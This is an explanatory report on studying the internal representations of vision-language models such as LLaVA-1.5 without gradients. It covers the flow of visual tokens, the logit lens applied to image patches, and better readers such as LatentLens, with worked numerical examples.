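# Analysing the internal representations of large vision-language models without gradients

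## What is inside a vision-language model, and what does it mean to study it without gradients?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What colour is the kettle?", it might output "red". To produce that answer, the network computes tens of thousands of vectors (lists of numbers), none of them labelled. Researchers who study internal representations try to work out what those vectors represent and what they contribute to the answer.

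Most vision-language models join an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, to a language model, which predicts text one piece at a time. The language model is by far the bigger part. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which many of these studies use, it holds more than 95% of the parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

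Many tools for explaining neural networks rely on gradients. A gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to an input, an internal state or a weight, and computing one requires a backward pass through the network from its output. Other methods need only forward passes, the ordinary runs from input to output.

### One image and one question through LLaVA-1.5-7B

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but researchers still use it because it is small, anyone can download its weights, and its design is among the simplest of its kind.

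The software crops the kitchen photograph to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The patches go into the image encoder, a 24-layer network from the CLIP family, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Inside the encoder, each patch can attend to all the others, so the vector for a patch of kettle already carries some information about the stove beside it. LLaVA takes one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

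The projector, a small network, then maps each of these vectors into the language model's input space, where every vector has 4,096 numbers. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector. Liu and colleagues replaced it with two layers and a nonlinearity between them, and the 7B model's score on the perception benchmark MME rose modestly, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. The projector outputs a visual token for each patch. This token is a vector of the same length as a word's vector, but it need not resemble the vector of any actual word.

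*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the projector learns from captioned images while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the second, the projector and the language model both learn from examples of instructions and responses. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages used 558,000 and 665,000 examples and took about 26 hours on eight A100 processors. Before these stages, its language model, Vicuna-7B, had trained only on text.

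The software puts the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words) and the visual tokens in one sequence. A placeholder marks where the picture belongs, and the software repeats it once for every visual token, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library. The 576 visual tokens keep the order of the grid, row by row, so the 301st belongs to the thirteenth patch of the thirteenth row, and any number computed at that position corresponds to a known place in the photograph. The question follows the visual tokens, perhaps with the sentence that Liu and colleagues append to get short replies: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

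The sequence then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads (1,024 in all), parallel units that copy information between positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary item. The vocabulary has 32,064 items according to Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, the settings file that accompanies one copy of the model. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "Red" has the highest probability, the model adds it to the sequence and runs again for the next token.

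### The arithmetic of one layer

Write h(l) for the hidden state, the vector that one position holds after layer l. The input to the first layer is h(0). Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the update that every layer performs at every position:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here a(l) is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time. Each layer adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The final state at the last position is therefore the input vector plus 1,024 head outputs plus 32 feed-forward outputs, so it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to "Red".

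A head works on all positions at once. Three matrices turn the state at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v, of 128 numbers each (4,096 divided among 32 heads). For a position s that gathers information and a position t that supplies it, the attention weight is

w(s, t) = softmax over t of [ q(s) · k(t) / √128 + M(s, t) ]

and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at s is

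head output(s) = [ sum over t of w(s, t) v(t) ] W_O

The softmax turns the scores at each position s into positive weights that sum to one. The head's matrix W_O maps the mixture of values back to 4,096 numbers. The causal mask M is 0 when t is at or before s and minus infinity when t comes after s, so later positions get a weight of exactly zero. The formulas leave out some details, such as the rescaling of each state before it enters a sublayer.

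An attention weight gives only the proportions of the mixture. The head's output also depends on the values and on W_O, so a head can put most of its weight on the kettle and add almost nothing. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention can carry information about the kettle from the visual tokens to the position where the model produces its answer.

### What the state of a visual token can depend on

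The question comes after the image in the sequence, so the causal mask prevents visual tokens from attending to it. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, list the permitted directions of information flow as image to question, image to generated text, and question to generated text. The hidden states at all 576 visual positions are therefore the same in all 32 layers whether the question is about the kettle or the floor, and they stay fixed while the model generates its reply.

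A researcher can therefore compute these states once and reuse them for any number of questions. The visual positions also contain no information about the question. If the model answers one question about a picture well and another badly, the difference must arise at the text positions, from what they extract from the same visual states.

Visual tokens can, however, attend to text that comes before the picture. In the usual arrangement, which *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes, this text is a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the projector's output is independent of all text. That independence holds for the visual input to the first layer but not for the states above it. If the question comes before the picture, the visual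 states may well depend on the question.

LLaVA applies the causal mask among the visual tokens too. Within the language model, a patch in the top row cannot attend to one in the bottom row, although the encoder has already mixed information from both. This restriction seems to matter little. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) reports that lifting the mask among visual tokens when ranking them to discard the less useful ones left performance the same or slightly better.

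Other models mask attention differently. In Gemma 3, the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions but still not to a later question, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). PaliGemma drops the mask over the whole input, so its image tokens can "lookahead" at the task, as *PaliGemma* (2024) puts it. The visual states of such a model may therefore depend on the question.

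### What "without gradients" covers

In this report, an analysis is gradient-free if it computes no derivatives through the model being studied. The researcher runs the model forward, stores or changes some of its internal states, and compares outputs. The researcher may also fit a probe, which is a small classifier or retriever that learns to predict a label such as "red" or "blue" from stored hidden states. Training the probe usually involves gradients, but they are not passed back into the model, which stays unchanged.

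Some methods require no training. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the words that score highest. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *LATENTLENS* that this amounts to an unsupervised linear probe, since it uses the model's own matrix instead of one fitted to labelled data. Their own method compares a visual token's state with states that the language model produced while processing ordinary sentences.

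A more common division, used in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), separates methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Both groups include forward-pass methods. Reading a hidden state is observation, while blocking a connection, or replacing a component's output with zero or an average value (ablation), is intervention. The survey also lists the visualisation of gradients as observation, so that group includes methods that the definition excludes.

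Gradient methods measure how much an answer's score would change if some number in the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional image networks, averages the gradient of the score over each coarse feature map in the last convolutional layer to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves a heat map of, for example, 14 by 14 cells. Transformers need an adapted version. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses one that multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients and sums over heads and layers. The plain gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gives the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0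 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 entirely because of x. The paper's method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance. With a baseline of x = 0, the example gives ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the contributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

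One reason to avoid gradients is memory, since a backward pass needs the intermediate values of every layer, as *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) explains. With the dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a sequence of 640 tokens, the formula in that paper gives about 5 GB, on top of some 14 GB of weights. (The formula describes training; attribution to the input alone needs less memory, and recomputing values instead of storing them saves more but takes longer.) Another reason is that users of a deployed model may be unable to run a backward pass. Hugging Face's model card *llava 1.5 7b hf*, for example, shows how to run the model on a server that accepts a picture and a question and returns only text. Quantised copies, whose weights are rounded to a few bits, can still allow gradients if the software supports a backward pass through them, and *Static Gradient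 Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) mentions a gradient run on a 4-bit model. Gradients can also be noisy. Maps from plain gradients often fail to pick out the relevant part of the input, according to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), and *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports the same problem for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients in deep vision-language models. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) recalls the more worrying result that some of these maps look much the same after someone has randomised the model or its data.

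Unreliability is a weaker reason to avoid gradients than memory use or lack of access. *GrAInS* (2025) compared several gradient methods on language and vision-language models and found integrated gradients the most reliable, and GLIMPSE itself combines gradients with attention. Some of the bad results may come from computing too few gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues expected integrated gradients to need 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, while *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used eight steps on its vision-language models. Neo and colleagues do provide some direct evidence that integrated gradients can be unreliable. They used the method, with 50 steps, to choose the visual tokens that mattered most for recognising an object, but removing those tokens did less damage than removing a similar number at and around the object's location in the image.

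Using only forward passes is not always faster than computing gradients, either. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) counts the passes needed to find out which of 50 image regions matter. Masking them one at a time takes 50 forward passes, a gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass, and using attention weights saved from the original run takes no further passes. Selvaraju and colleagues promoted Grad-CAM for the same reason, saying it was typically ten times more efficient than covering up parts of the image.

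### What each level of access permits

Researchers can choose whether to use gradients with LLaVA, but with many other models they have no choice because the developer decides what outsiders can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internals) and white-box access (everything, including gradients). Its grey-box category includes both output probabilities and internal activations. The table separates these two because they are very different resources for studying representations.

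| What the researcher obtains | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Altering the picture or the question and comparing answers; repeating a query to see how often each answer comes up |
| Output probabilities | The same experiments with a graded result, such as how far the probability of "red" falls when a grey box covers the kettle |
| Hidden states and attention weights | Probes, comparison with stored text states, maps of where each head attends |
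| Full weights | The logit lens, the output of single heads, blocked connections, ablation, and gradients for those who want them |

Probabilities reveal more than text alone. Suppose that covering the kettle lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.6. A single pair of probabilities shows this change, but someone who gets only text might need dozens of repeated queries to notice it, because the model would still usually answer "red". Some established techniques need only these probabilities. RISE, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among the gradient-free methods for image networks, covers random parts of a picture many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the probability stayed high.

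Stored hidden states are enough for any analysis that only reads them. The logit lens is a borderline case because it also needs the unembedding matrix, which is part of the weights. Interventions require control over the model's computation. Full weights give that control, but a developer could also provide it through an interface while keeping the parameters on its own servers, which Charnock and colleagues favour for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluators currently get little beyond text.

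### Containing, using and carrying

If a probe recovers "red" from the visual tokens over the kettle, those states contain the colour, at least in a form that this probe can extract. This doesn't show whether the model used it. The model may have answered "red" because most kettles in its training data were red, without using the patches at all. Kaduri and colleagues make the same distinction between tools when they contrast the logit lens, which reveals what information a layer encodes, with blocking attention, which shows how information moves.

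*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a case in which LLaVA mentioned benches that were not in a picture of a skateboarder. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe on its states gave a high probability for "bench" at certain visual tokens, so the error was already present in the visual states. The probe result does not establish that these tokens caused the false word, and the paper says only that the mistake "may originate" there.

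To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene, for example by replacing the vectors that may carry it with an average or by blocking attention to them, and see whether the answer changes. A change is good evidence of use, provided that the intervention did not simply push the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the encoder may also have spread the colour to neighbouring tokens, or an earlier layer may already have copied it to the question tokens.

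Identifying which component carries the information is a narrower question. Blocking all attention from the question to the kettle patches in layers 10 to 20 might show that the colour information moves from the patches to the question somewhere in those layers. It would not show which of the 352 heads in those layers moved it, or whether twenty of them each moved a little.

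## What does the logit lens show when it is applied to visual tokens?

After its last layer, a vision-language model converts the state at the final position into one score per vocabulary item. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from any layer and position, including the 576 positions that hold the picture. If the visual tokens over the kettle contain its colour in a form close to the word "red", that word should have one of the highest scores.

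A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 with GPT-2, a text-only model. GPT-2's early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses at the next word. The guesses improved from layer to layer, and many came close to the model's final prediction well before the last layer. In 2024, at least two groups independently applied the lens to visual tokens.

### From a hidden state to a ranked list of words

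The researcher runs the model once and stores the hidden state h that one position holds after one layer. The next step is to apply the normalisation that the model itself uses after its last layer, and then to multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of numbers per vocabulary item. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, gives the formula as

word probabilities = softmax( W_U · norm(h) )

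Each logit is the dot product of the normalised state with one word's row, and sorting the logits gives the ranked list.

In this example, the model's states have two numbers each, its vocabulary has three words, and we skip normalisation for now. The calculation for the state (2, 1) is as follows.

| Word | Its row in W_U | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
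| dog | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| the | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| cat | (0.5, −0.5) | 2×0.5 − 1×0.5 = 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

The reading is "dog". Any vector gets a top word in this way, even random noise, so a single reading proves little.

The normalisation in LLaVA-1.5's language model divides a state by its root mean square and then multiplies each number by a learned weight. In the example, the division alone turns (2, 1) into (1.26, 0.63), which keeps the words in the same order but lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.52. The learned weights stretch some numbers more than others and can change the order, so it matters whether a researcher includes the normalisation. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its definition of the lens. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate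 Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out of its formula, although code for the lens often applies it.

The logit lens can work on middle layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to use the same coordinates, though nothing guarantees that they will. A model could rotate its states after every layer, undo the rotation before using them, and give the same answers, but its middle layers would decode to gibberish. A state may therefore contain information that the lens can't decode.

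### Why success on pictures was a surprise

Training a text model pushes the state at every position towards predicting the next word, and the logit lens reads out that prediction. LLaVA's training has no such target at image positions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) gives the standard loss, which averages over the answer tokens and excludes the visual tokens. Training can shape a visual token's state only indirectly, through what the text positions later copy from it. The state after the last layer gets no training signal, because no later layer reads it and the model discards the prediction at that position.

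The projector's output also gave little reason to expect the logit lens to work on visual tokens. Neo and colleagues point out that these vectors have no evident meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

The most likely explanation for the lens's success is that the layers come from a text model. Vicuna's 32 layers had learned to move states towards words before they processed any pictures, and they perform the same operations on whatever vectors they receive. Neo and colleagues similarly suggest that a known account of text models, in which layers build a prediction by promoting concepts in the vocabulary, may also apply to models whose only training on images was fine-tuning.

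An example from Krojer and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave a model pictures of written text. At one patch, their own method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", which a text model might well predict after "couch". So the logit lens may return a word that would plausibly follow the patch's content rather than one that names it.

### How often an object's patches decode to its name

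Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, using photographs from COCO, in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories. They took 170 images with an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels, which they describe as roughly half the width and a third of the height of the picture. They decoded the visual tokens at every layer and kept the top word for each. For each image, they found the layer where the largest share of the object's patches decoded to the correct class. That share averaged 23.7%, and the best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33. The 33 presumably includes the input to the first layer.

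An object of the stated size covers a sixth of the grid, or 96 patches, so about 23 of them would decode to its name. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, random guessing would almost never produce a single match. However, the researchers chose the best layer separately for each image, so using any one layer for all 170 images would give at most the same average match rate, and probably a lower one.

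Qwen2-VL-2B did much worse. Over 253 images, 6.5% of the visual tokens decoded to the correct class in the best layer, which was on average layer 25.1 of 29. Unlike in LLaVA, some tokens decoded correctly even in early layers. The two models differ in size, image encoder, training data and other ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the rate is lower.

The LLaVA result might not depend on what each patch shows, because a model that has recognised a microwave might produce "microwave" at every position. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a control for this in models that take video. It measured the share of tokens over an object whose top word matched the object or action in question, and the average probability of that word. Both were low in early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off. The rise was much stronger at the object's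 tokens than at comparison tokens. A 34-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with the rise starting around layer 40.

Zhang and colleagues also followed a single grid position from frame to frame while a person stood up. Words related to "sitting" persisted after the person had begun to rise, and only gradually gave way to "standing". They take this as a sign that the models describe each frame rather than represent the change itself, but a few examples can't establish that.

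### Finer words, other languages and a stray count

Many of the words Neo and colleagues found were more specific than a class label. Patches of a patterned sweater gave "swe" and "diam", which they read as the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond", and "cross", which they read as a description of the pattern. A child's face gave "look" and "gaz", presumably from "gaze". The researchers acknowledge that completing such fragments is guesswork.

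In a picture of a switch, some positions decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on Llama, the family of text models Vicuna is derived from, had found English words in the middle layers even when the model was working in another language. These are all selected examples, with no count of how often such readings occur.

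For a picture of a bunch of apples, the logit lens produced numbers, possibly the number of apples, at patches of background. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at those positions with an average token, which removes any information the encoder had put there. The model's description of the picture did not change, and the lens still produced numbers at the same positions.

So the numbers did not come from the visual input at those patches. The language model may have computed them by attending to apple patches earlier in the sequence, or it may tend to produce numbers there regardless of the picture. Varying the number of apples would help distinguish these explanations. Neo and colleagues lean towards calling the numbers an artefact of the language model's processing. In either case, a word decoded at a patch does not necessarily describe anything in that patch or anything the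 model needs there.

### From words to a map

The logit lens can also give the probability of one chosen word at every patch, rather than the top word at each. For "kettle", this gives 576 probabilities, and since the visual tokens keep the order of the grid, they form a 24-by-24 map of where "kettle" is more or less probable.

Jiang and colleagues built such maps by taking the word's highest probability in any layer at each patch. They call the highest value on the map the model's internal confidence that the object is present. They computed it for all 80 COCO categories on 5,000 images, using two models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and it tended to be higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones.

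They then tested how well the maps locate objects in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. LLaVA named the object, and the researchers enlarged the map for that name to the size of the picture and marked every point above a threshold as part of the object. They scored the results by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. The lens maps averaged 54.3%, compared with 39.3% for maps made from LLaVA's attention weights, which show where the model attends in the image as it generates words.

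A method that uses only the image encoder scored 53.6%, and its mean average precision was slightly higher than the lens's (80.2% against 79.9%). The encoder's output may therefore already contain most of the information about location. The lens shows that this information survives many layers of a language model that was not trained to draw outlines.

Neo and colleagues suggest that the lens could provide coarse outlines for "little to no extra computation". That is fair for a single layer, since by a rough count, decoding 576 states takes about 2% of the arithmetic of the forward pass that produced them. But taking the maximum over all 32 layers, as Jiang and colleagues did, adds more than half a forward pass.

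Maps from newer models are often worse. In their paper on logit-lens supervision, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki show maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B that only partly cover the right object. They attribute this to the mixing of visual and text tokens, which they say moves local information from the visual tokens to the text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the causal mask, which prevents the question from changing the states of the visual tokens before it.

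A later paper, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026), offers a better explanation, which is that some visual tokens have states that are unusually long vectors. Doubling the toy state to (4, 2) doubles every logit and raises the probability of "dog" from 0.63 to 0.84, although the state's direction is unchanged. A few very long states can therefore dominate a map, and the rest of the object fades because the colour scale adapts to the highest values. However, the paper's formula omits the final normalisation, which removes most differences in length, so it is unclear how much of the problem would remain with the full method.

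The effect on the scores was also modest. On RefCOCO, where the task is to outline the object a phrase describes, the lens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 63.2% intersection over union, pooled across all images. A variant that compares only directions, not lengths, reached 66.2%. Feucht and colleagues got far lower scores for the lens on COCO photographs, 16.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 22.3% for Qwen3-VL-2B. They suspect that these models store general information about the picture at arbitrary patches. The experiments used different pictures and ways of averaging, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

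Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take their maps from the last layer, arguing that only this layer is directly aligned with the unembedding matrix. But no layer follows it to copy information from a visual token's final state, so these maps cannot show what the model used to answer. At best, they show what was probably in earlier states that later layers could still use.

### Scoring a word that splits into pieces

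The logit lens gives a probability for each vocabulary item, and an item is often only part of a word. For example, a model might split "microwave" into "mic" and "rowave", and the lens might give them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 at a patch. Researchers have combined such probabilities into a single score for the word in several ways.

Zhang and colleagues add the probabilities of the two pieces of "microwave", which gives 0.32. When they check the top word against the target, they accept any piece of the target as a match. Jiang and colleagues use the larger probability, 0.30, to decide whether an object is present, but the mean, 0.16, to draw its outline. With a threshold of 0.2, the patch would count as microwave under the sum or the maximum, but as background under the mean.

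None of these numbers is the probability of the whole word, because the lens decodes one state at a time and the model would have to produce "mic" at one position and "rowave" at the next. The sum is the probability that the next token is any one of the pieces. Jiang and colleagues warn that pieces shared by many words add noise. In this example, an image patch showing part of a microphone could also score highly on "mic".

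In the angular-supervision paper, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki average the unembedding rows of a word's pieces, then average over the content words of a phrase, before scoring. "The lady with the blue shirt" becomes the average of "lady", "blue" and "shirt". This gives a single direction to compare with each patch, but it loses the grammar, so a blue car next to the lady would also score on "blue".

Feucht and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only names that are single items in the vocabulary, which leaves 56 of the 80 COCO categories for the Qwen3 models. This is the cleanest choice, but these names are probably more common words, and the lens may do better on those.

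### The patches that do not decode to the object's name

The result on LLaVA supports the claim that, in the later layers, the logit lens ranks an object's name above every other word for 24% of the visual tokens over that object, although nobody trained the model to do this. The result doesn't show what the other 76% contain.

Some of them probably hold an accurate description that is scored as an error. COCO has a category for people but none for sweaters, so a patch of sweater is labelled as part of a person, and both "swe" and "diam" count as errors. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a plate whose patches decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. A patch with "white" in first place and "plate" in second would fail a test based only on the top word. The paper instead records each word's rank, which is one plus the number of words with a higher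 logit, so "plate" would have a rank of 2.

Other patches decode to words with no visual content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes patches whose states in layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component of the states that they attribute to text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". If this is common, the name of the object is often present but scores lower than words that are frequent in all text.

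A more lenient test finds more, at least in some models. Krojer and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether any of the top five words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. In late layers, 60 to 80% of visual tokens passed for the models they built on the language model OLMo. The average over all their models and layers was only 24%, against 68% for their own method. (The resemblance to 23.7% is a coincidence, since the two tests differ in almost every respect.)

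Many of the remaining patches may also contain little about the object. When Neo and colleagues replaced all the tokens over an object, LLaVA often failed to identify it, so those tokens matter as a group. But the experiment replaced patches that decode to the object's name along with those that don't. Replacing only the patches that don't would show whether the model can identify the object without them.

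## Why does the logit lens miss much of what visual tokens hold, and what reads them better?

If the logit lens doesn't decode an image patch showing a kettle to "kettle", the patch's state may contain little about the kettle, or the lens may be unable to read what is there. Several papers from 2026 suggest that the lens often misses information that is present. Some of its failures occur because the unembedding matrix serves a different purpose in the model, and some because visual tokens contain information besides the object.

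### A matrix made for predicting the next word

The unembedding matrix is made for states from the last layer, and visual tokens start out especially far from text. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a projector between the two. At each layer they compared the average image-token state with the average text-token state by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. The logit lens does worst in early layers, as we would expect if visual states become text-like only gradually. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built, the lens gave a word related to the picture for fewer than 25% of visual tokens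 in the lower layers.

The lens also returns only single tokens, so it cannot return phrases or words that the tokenizer splits. One of these models splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", so the lens cannot return the whole word, however clearly a state represents a belfry.

The matrix also scores what should come next rather than what a position contains, as when the written word "couch" decoded to "potato". Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) show the difference on text in *MicroLens*, where they gave the model Gemma-3-4B a prompt that ended with "France" and called for the capital. When they added the unembedding row for another capital, such as "Tokyo", to the state at the last position, the model gave that capital for at least 90% of the test items from layer 7 onwards. They then edited the position of the country's name, using the unembedding rows as directions and replacing the direction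 for "France" with the one for "Japan". The model gave the new country's capital in at most 6% of cases, whichever layer they edited. So a word's row seems to represent what a position is about to output much more than what later positions take from it, and only the latter matters for a visual token.

### A component that many visual tokens share

*When Language Overwrites Vision* removes a text-like component from patches that decode to commas and articles. To find this component, the researchers took the embeddings of caption tokens from the training data and computed their mean m and their principal components, the directions k₁, k₂ and so on along which the embeddings vary most. The top few directions were nearly the same for every caption collection they tried. They removed these directions from a visual state v:

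v′ = v − sum over the top directions of [ (v − m) · kᵢ ] kᵢ

The three-word vocabulary from the previous section shows how this can change a reading. Its rows are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "the" and (0.5, −0.5) for "cat". Suppose a patch showing a dog has the state (2, 3). The logits are 2, 3 and −0.5, so the lens returns "the". If the mean is zero and the second number is the shared component, removing that component leaves (2, 0). The logits become 2, 0 and 1, and the lens returns "dog". The original state also encoded the dog, but the lens puts the word with the largest score first, even if that score is equally large for every patch.

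The paper also argues that this component comes from forcing visual tokens to resemble text, and that it makes models mention objects that aren't there. Removing it reduced the share of descriptions with at least one absent object from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA also named slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1%, down from 77.9%), so part of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects overall. The evidence about decoding is more limited, covering only 11 patches from four pictures.

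A shared component can hide an object even when it doesn't come from text statistics. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) used a related lens on Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the averaged visual state of almost any picture gave words such as "photo" and "image", which are accurate but don't identify what the picture shows. They then averaged the states of many ordinary photographs and subtracted the result before decoding, after which "bicycle" ranked much higher for a picture of a bicycle. This method favours words that distinguish a picture from the average one, so it could also lower the rank of a correct word for something common. If most of the reference photographs contained people, for instance, "person" might drop out of the list.

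### Content that leaves its patch

The lens also fails at a patch if the relevant content has moved elsewhere. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki think this happens because ordinary training doesn't require visual tokens to keep representing their own patches. The causal mask prevents visual tokens from taking in content from a question that comes after them, but content can still spread between patches in both the image encoder and the language model.

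Their remedy is an extra training loss. For a photograph with a box drawn around a cat, let p be the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at a patch after the last layer. The loss is

average over patches in the box of −log p, plus average over the other patches of −log(1 − p)

A patch in the box adds 2.30 to the loss when p is 0.1 and only 0.11 when p is 0.9. For a patch outside the box, the two values are reversed. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki multiply this loss by 0.5 and add it to the usual next-token loss. After fine-tuning with it, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had sharper logit lens maps and did better on tests of locating objects and not hallucinating absent ones. They answered general questions about as well as before.

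The improvement doesn't show that the content had left its patch. Training a patch to decode to "cat" would sharpen the maps even if the original state had represented the cat in a direction that the lens couldn't read. The loss also trains background patches inside the box to decode to "cat", since boxes rarely fit an animal closely. To find out where an existing model holds a patch's content, researchers need a better way to read its states.

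### Scoring, ranking and returning

Krojer and colleagues describe such lenses with a common scheme. Each lens has a set of possible descriptions, each with at least one reference vector. The lens scores a hidden state against every reference vector and returns the highest-scoring descriptions. Their method, LatentLens, changes both the vectors and the descriptions.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | What it returns |
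|---|---|---|---|
| Input-embedding lens | Rows of the matrix that turns input words into vectors | Cosine similarity | Vocabulary items |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Dot product | Vocabulary items |
| LatentLens | States of words in captions, from eight layers | Cosine similarity | Captions, with the matching word marked |

The input-embedding lens is based on the reasonable guess that the projector's output resembles word embeddings, since it enters the language model where they normally do. How well the lens works depends heavily on the model. In Krojer and colleagues' tests of models built on OLMo, 34 to 62% of visual tokens had a related word among the top five, from the input layer onwards. In models built on Qwen2, fewer than 20% did.

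Lee and colleagues found that image tokens at the input of GLM-5.2 resemble word embeddings barely more than random vectors do. After subtracting the average embedding, they looked for the word embedding most similar to each image token. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length. The two results may not conflict even where the models are alike, since a sensible word can rank first with a very low similarity. But they make the input-embedding lens a poor choice for a model that nobody has tested it on.

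Both older lenses compare a state from any layer with the same fixed vectors, which come from either the beginning or the end of the model. LatentLens instead compares it with intermediate states that the language model produced while processing text.

### Matching visual tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues first ran the language model on 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. They stored the state of each word or word piece at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end, keeping at most 20 examples per vocabulary item at each layer. For one language model, the forward passes took about two hours on a GPU, and the stored states took up about 26 GB.

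The method decodes a visual token by computing the cosine similarity between its state and every stored state, from any layer. The captions that the five closest states came from serve as the token's description. For example, a patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". Searching for all the patches of one image takes about 29 milliseconds.

Because of the causal mask, the stored state for "clocks" depends on the words before it in the caption, which can make the match more specific. The researchers checked 50 successful matches by hand and found that the preceding words improved the description in 64%, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. The caption also solves the problem of word fragments, because a match on one piece of "belfry" can be extended to the whole word.

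They tested the method on 15 models, nine of which they built by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the projectors, on detailed captions. For each model and layer, GPT-5 judged the top five words for 100 patches from 100 photographs. On average, 32% of visual tokens passed with the input-embedding lens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 68% for LatentLens. With LatentLens, almost all of the nine models they built stayed between 60 and 85% at every layer, so it works where the logit lens is weakest.

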